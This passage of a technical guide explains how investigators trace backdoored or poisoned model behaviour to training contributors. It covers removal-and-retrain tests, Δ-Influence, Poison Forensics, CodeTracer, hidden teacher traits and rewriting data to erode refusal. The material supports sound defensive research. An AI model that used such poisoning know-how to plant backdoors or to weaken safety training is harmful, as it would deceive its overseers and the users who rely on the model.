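InfoLoss scores sets, so it can account for copies held by several contributors. Suppose the training set contains only m identical poisoned photographs, all dot products are 1 and σ² is 1, which makes the variance 1/(m + 1). If contributors 3 and 7 hold 20 copies each, m is 40. Removing one contributor's copies loses ½ log(41/21), or 0.33 nats (a unit of information), while removing both contributors' copies loses ½ log 41, or 1.86 nats. The two separate losses add up to only 0.67 nats, so scoring the contributors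 one at a time would greatly understate their joint effect.

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method builds a set greedily by repeatedly removing the example whose absence adds the most uncertainty. In this small case, removing the first copy loses only 0.012 nats, but each removal makes the remaining copies more important, and removing the last one loses 0.35. In a real dataset, the search might never start on the copies, because an unrelated example could have a larger effect than any single copy. Tailor and colleagues point out that greedy selection has no performance guarantee for InfoLoss. For InfoGain, it is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best achievable value for a set of the same size.

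Like kNN retrieval, InfoLoss and InfoGain do not use the training labels. The variance depends on the inputs and the model's gradients, and the score is the same whether an example pushes towards the answer or away from it. Contributor 5's correctly labelled trucks with white stickers could therefore score highly. The ten-trigger test could not reveal this weakness because it contained no harmless examples with a trigger.

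### What several attackers do to a nearest-neighbour search

Neither Rose and colleagues nor Tailor and colleagues compare gradient scores with kNN retrieval as the number of attackers grows, so the comparison has to be inferred from how the methods work.

If the representations stay fixed, attackers whose examples are far from the query have no effect on a kNN list, because the similarity between a white-square truck and the query does not depend on any other photograph. If an attacker added 1,000 cats with yellow stripes, the 50 nearest neighbours would stay the same as long as every cat was further from the query than the fiftieth neighbour. This no longer holds if the investigator whitens the vectors, because the mean and covariance depend on the whole dataset. Whitening also shrinks directions in which many examples vary, so adding a large amount of poison could make the trigger less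 prominent.

Attackers whose poison lies near the query take up places on the list of nearest neighbours. If 200 poisoned photographs are responsible and the list holds 50 (k = 50), recall cannot exceed 25%, even if every photograph on the list is poisoned. The same limit applies to the top 50 of any gradient ranking.

Crowding can hide a contributor who supplied only a little of the poison. Suppose one guilty contributor holds five of the 200 photographs, and all 200 are about equally close to the query. A list of 50 then has a 23% chance of including none of the five. The investigator can avoid this by searching each contributor's data separately and averaging the top few similarities, as UTrace does with gradient scores. One contributor's photographs then cannot displace another's, but the investigator still needs a threshold and has to deal with masking.

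Crowding is worse for filters such as Deep k-NN, which compare an example's label with those of its neighbours. Four attackers who each place 20 poisoned examples with the same false label in one neighbourhood have the same effect as one attacker with 80, so the filter needs a k above 160, rather than the k above 40 needed for one attacker's 20 examples.

Because the model trains on the attackers' data, those data also change its representations. More poison with the same trigger may teach the network to represent that trigger more strongly, which would make the poisoned examples easier to retrieve. Attackers with different triggers and the same false label may have the opposite effect if the network learns to represent all their triggers alike. Extra poison also changes gradient scores, since the model may learn the backdoor sooner. Raw dot products at later checkpoints would then shrink,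 and even UTrace could miss most of the learning if it happened between two saved checkpoints.

With either method, an investigator who receives several complaints should keep those about different behaviours separate. Suppose three independent attackers each score 0.9 on the query for the behaviour they caused and 0.1 on the other two. Each attacker averages 0.37, so an innocent contributor who scores 0.4 on all three would rank above them. Taking each contributor's highest score instead puts the attackers first, but it also gives innocent contributors more chances to exceed a threshold by luck, so the threshold has to rise with the number of queries.

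Contributors can also inflate their own scores, so a high score may reflect manipulation instead of a real effect on the model.

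## Confirming a suspect by removing data and retraining

An example can rank highly because it caused the bad output, but also because it resembles the query, has a large gradient or was deliberately tuned to score highly. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that the example caused the output. To confirm the cause, the investigator removes the suspected examples from the training set, retrains the model and checks whether the bad behaviour has gone.

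### The removal test

A single photograph is a poor measure of the behaviour, because retraining on the same data can change the answer to a borderline query. If the suspects share a visible feature, such as a white square, the investigator can paste it onto a few hundred new photographs of trucks, cars and ships and measure the attack success rate, which is the share that the model labels "bird".

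The investigator also needs a control, which is to remove an equal number of random examples with the same labels and format, and retrain again. Write A(D) for the attack success rate after training on dataset D, S for the suspects and R for the random examples. The effect of the suspects is then

$$\text{effect}=A(D\setminus R)-A(D\setminus S)$$

averaged over several training runs, with a new random set each time. If the two rates are 94% and 3%, the suspects account for nearly all of the behaviour. If both are 60%, the suspects matter no more than any other examples, even if the original model's rate was 95%.

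Sometimes the investigator has only one query. Suppose the model answers "bird" in all five runs retrained without randomly chosen examples and in none of the five retrained without the suspects. If removing the suspects had the same effect as removing random examples, all five "bird" answers would come from the random-removal runs only once in 252 times. With three runs of each kind, the same split would occur once in 20 times, which is weak evidence when there are ten contributors to test.

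A positive result implicates the set as a whole, not each photograph in it. If the investigator removed 60 suspects and only 20 were planted, the backdoor would still disappear. To find which suspects were responsible, the investigator can restore one contributor's suspects at a time and retrain. This also works when contributors hold copies of the same poison. If contributors 3 and 7 do, restoring either set alone brings the backdoor back. If each contributor holds too little poison to create the backdoor alone, the investigator has to restore them in pairs.

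Another option is to train on the suspects alone. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on datasets such as insecure code and bad medical advice. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make the model significantly more malicious than training on everything. If the behaviour doesn't appear, however, the suspects could still be responsible, because Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned data works only alongside other contributors' clean data. Restoring the suspects to the full dataset avoids this problem.

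### What happens when some poison remains

A removal test can also fail because the investigator missed some of the poison. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which retraining without a random half of the planted images failed to remove a simple backdoor, while retraining without all of them succeeded. Souly and colleagues' results suggest the same for language models. If an attacker plants 500 documents and the investigator finds 200, the remaining 300 are more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in those experiments.

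The share of poisoned data an investigator must find depends on the attack. Li and colleagues had to remove nearly all of it when the trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole image. For Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack on chosen inputs, they found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, yet retraining without the flagged images cut the attack's success rate to zero. Removing the other 80.6% instead left it at 100%. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success.

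That comparison lacks a matched control. At the reported precision, the first set contained about 2,900 images, nearly all of them clean, while the second contained about 400 images, all poisoned. Some of the clean images may have helped the attack, or removing so many images may have been enough to disrupt it. The experiment does show that a planted example does not necessarily cause the behaviour, though finding one that had no effect may still lead an investigator to an attacker.

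### The cost of retraining

The classifier in the running case takes little compute to retrain, but few investigators could retrain a large language model from scratch to test a suspicion. If the suspect data entered at a late stage of training, only that stage needs repeating. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* studies a harmful behaviour that arose during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Each test either removes the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swaps their accepted and rejected responses, then retrains from the checkpoint saved just before that stage. The baseline repeats the stage on the unmodified data.

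Continuing to train the existing model without the suspects may also work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this removed poison about as well as full retraining and kept accuracy high, even when many of the flagged images were clean. Two faster methods, one that raises the loss on the suspects and one that weakens the parameters most associated with them, also removed the poison but reduced accuracy when there were many false positives.

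Continuing to train the model without the suspect examples gives weaker evidence that they caused the behaviour than retraining from scratch does, because a backdoor may fade during further training whichever examples the investigator leaves out. The control run should therefore continue for the same number of steps and leave out the same number of randomly chosen examples.

### Two earlier tools: Poison Forensics and Δ-Influence

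Shan and colleagues introduced Poison Forensics in 2022 to narrow the search for the training examples responsible for a bad output. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the method clusters the training examples by their estimated influence on the model and discards clusters that show no association with the bad output. It repeats this on the remaining examples until only the apparently responsible ones are left. Copies of a photograph should fall into the same cluster, whoever supplied them, because their estimated influence is the same.

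The method depends on poisoned examples forming their own clusters. When Gao and colleagues planted insecure code in a fine-tuning set, Poison Forensics missed 17% to 89% of the planted files, depending on the attack. They say this is because the attackers wrote the code to look like everything around it.

Δ-Influence starts from a single bad output and looks at how influence scores change when the investigator alters the query. Each altered copy has a random new label and an ordinary distortion, such as blurring, rotation or a shift in colour. For the j-th altered copy q_j, the change in a training example's score is

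$$\Delta_j(z)=I(z;q_j)-I(z;q)$$

The method flags an example if its score falls by more than a set amount on nearly all the copies. Suppose one of the planted trucks scores 4.0 on the original query and −0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 on three copies, which are falls of 4.5, 4.2 and 3.9. A clean bird scores 3.0 on the original and −0.4, 2.6 and 2.8 on the copies, which are falls of 3.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the threshold is a fall of 2, the method flags the truck, which exceeds it on all three copies, but not the bird, which exceeds it on only one.

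Both alterations are necessary. For a visible patch on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poisoned images, but with a precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) of only 4.0%. Changing only the image found 68.9%, with a precision of 14.4%. Changing both found 99.1%, with a precision of 17.6%.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on two datasets and counted a removal as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases, and ordinary EK-FAC scores succeeded in three. But Δ-Influence's precision ranged from 2.1% to 37.3%, so in every case most of the images it flagged were clean. This is tolerable for repairing a model, since losing some clean images reduces accuracy only slightly, but such a list is not enough evidence to accuse a contributor.

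Using more bad outputs as queries improves precision, up to a point. On a set of larger photographs with a visible patch, precision rose from 49.0% with one query to 66.7% with five, and hardly changed with ten.

### CodeTracer: retrieval followed by a judge

Gao and colleagues' own tool, CodeTracer, uses no gradients. It traces insecure suggestions from a code-completion model in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the bad completion and describes its unsafe behaviour in a structured "fingerprint", which includes the malicious snippet.
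2. A separate code encoder compares the snippet with every function in every training file. Each file's score is the highest cosine similarity of any of its functions, and CodeTracer keeps the top 500 files.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

Scoring each function separately prevents the rest of a long file from diluting a short malicious passage's score. The judge then rejects files that look similar but behave differently.

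The team hid 20 malicious files among 80,000 clean ones (140 for an attack that needs seven versions of each file). They tested eight attacks on three kinds of vulnerability, and CodeTracer's miss rate was at most 0.03 in all 24 tests. The attacks worked 17% to 89% of the time before the team removed the flagged files and retrained, and at most 3% of the time afterwards. Removing the files flagged by the ten competing methods left attack success high, so removing just any few dozen files would probably not have stopped the attacks. Tracing one completion with CodeTracer took 47 seconds or less and cost $0.33.

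CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. The paper rounds this to a false positive rate of 0.00, because there were 80,000 clean files. But with 20 malicious files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were malicious. The judge checks for unsafe logic, and programmers acting in good faith also write insecure code, which may explain many of these errors. Removing all the flagged files and retraining cannot show which of them mattered.

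Fabricated complaints can also lead to false accusations. CodeTracer, like other tracing tools, relies on users to report bad outputs honestly, so an attacker could invent one that points to somebody else's files. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review reports. An investigator should also reproduce the output on the deployed model before searching.

### Behaviour spread thinly across the data

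A language model can judge whether code is insecure by reading it, but some poisoned training data has no visible sign. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied traits that pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its answers in *GhostBusters* (November 2026). They write that a language model judge works well when the training text displays the behaviour, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists possible reasons why a trait survives filtering, including that some examples show it too mildly for a filter to catch.

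The figures available for GhostBusters come second-hand from an AI-written summary, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026). It describes teacher models that answered ordinary prompts while having a hidden liking for Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each of 4,000 poisoned answers was paired with a clean answer to the same prompt, given without the hidden preference. The researchers replaced 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean versions and measured how often the student model mentioned the subject its teacher liked.

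| How the answers were chosen | Mention rate after replacement |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model judge | 54% |
| By MAGIC | 37% |
| By SwapMagic | 31% |

MAGIC is the exact-derivative approach described earlier for *MathaMAGICal*. SwapMagic is the team's new method for replacement. If the figures are right, influence scores detected something that the judge could not find by reading the text. According to Barlark, the team calls its setting unrealistically favourable and reports negative preliminary results in more realistic settings.

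Replacement generally worked better than deletion, but it also teaches the model something new, so unlike deletion it doesn't test what the model would have learned without the example. In the running case, relabelling a planted photograph "truck" would teach the classifier to ignore white squares, which could suppress a backdoor that came from somebody else's data.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC scores to find the fine-tuning examples that most supported or opposed a behaviour, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. They changed 2.5% of the data each time, kept the training order fixed and repeated each change on random examples. Their main test was whether four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. Rewriting shifted this behaviour strongly in the intended direction, while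 deletion and extra weight had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way.

A second test measured refusal of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's safety score on the HarmBench benchmark, where higher scores are safer. The score was 0.841 before any change.

| Change | Examples scored as supporting refusal | Examples scored as opposing refusal | Random examples |
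|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score less than deleting random examples, when it should have lowered it more. Rewriting the same examples to discourage refusal roughly halved the score. Much of that drop comes from the new responses themselves, since rewriting random examples also lowered the score to 0.631.

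When thousands of examples support a behaviour, it may persist after the suspect examples are removed because the remaining ones are enough to teach it. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence that the suspects did not contribute. If rewriting the suspects changes the behaviour, that is also only weak evidence that the originals caused it. Deletion is more conclusive for backdoors, which usually depend on a small set of examples that an investigator can remove completely.

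### A procedure for the running case

Suppose contributors 3 and 7 hold the same 20 poisoned photographs, and contributor 9 has 12 of its own, which show motorcycles with a white square and are labelled "bird". Contributor 5 has the unpoisoned photographs of delivery trucks. The investigator knows none of this and has only the photograph of the truck. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Reproduce the mistake.** Run the original photograph, uncropped, through the deployed classifier.
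2. **Make two shortlists.** Take the 50 nearest neighbours and the 50 examples with the highest normalised gradient scores, added up over saved checkpoints. Search each contributor's data separately as well, and run the controls for gradient size and hubs.
3. **Examine the disagreements.** Most of the planted trucks are on both lists. Six of contributor 5's delivery trucks are only on the kNN list, and their gradient scores are negative, which suggests that they are lookalikes. Real birds appear only on the gradient list, because they teach the same label without resembling the query. A few planted ships are there too, and they reveal that the suspects share a white square.
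4. **Search for the shared feature.** A direct search for white squares finds planted photographs that both lists missed. Suppose it misses contributor 9's, whose squares are fainter.
5. **Group the suspects by contributor.** There are 20 each from contributors 3 and 7. Include contributor 5's six trucks so that the test can clear them.
6. **Remove, retrain and compare.** Take out all 46 suspects, retrain five times and measure the attack success rate on new photographs with a white square. Do the same without 46 random photographs with the same labels.
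7. **Repeat if the behaviour persists.** Find a photograph that the retrained classifier still gets wrong and start again from step 2. A confirmed poisoned photograph is a less reliable query. In the *Δ-Influence* experiments with Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, searching from one left the attack working every time, while searching from a misclassified test image removed it.
8. **Restore each contributor's suspects in turn.** Start from the dataset without any suspects, and retrain after each restoration.

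| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 photographs | 95% |
| Without 46 random photographs | 94% |
| Without the 46 suspects from contributors 3, 5 and 7 | 41% |
| Also without contributor 9's 12 photographs | 2% |
| All 58 suspects removed, then contributor 3's restored | 92% |
| All 58 suspects removed, then contributor 7's restored | 92% |
| All 58 suspects removed, then contributor 5's restored | 2% |

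Training five times on each of seven datasets takes 35 runs, compared with 10,000 for exact leave-one-out effects. Contributors 3 and 7 each supplied enough poison to create the backdoor, and the test clears contributor 5. Contributor 9 needs no restoration run, because the third row already shows a 41% success rate with only its poison in the data. Removing only contributor 9's photographs from the full dataset would have revealed almost nothing.
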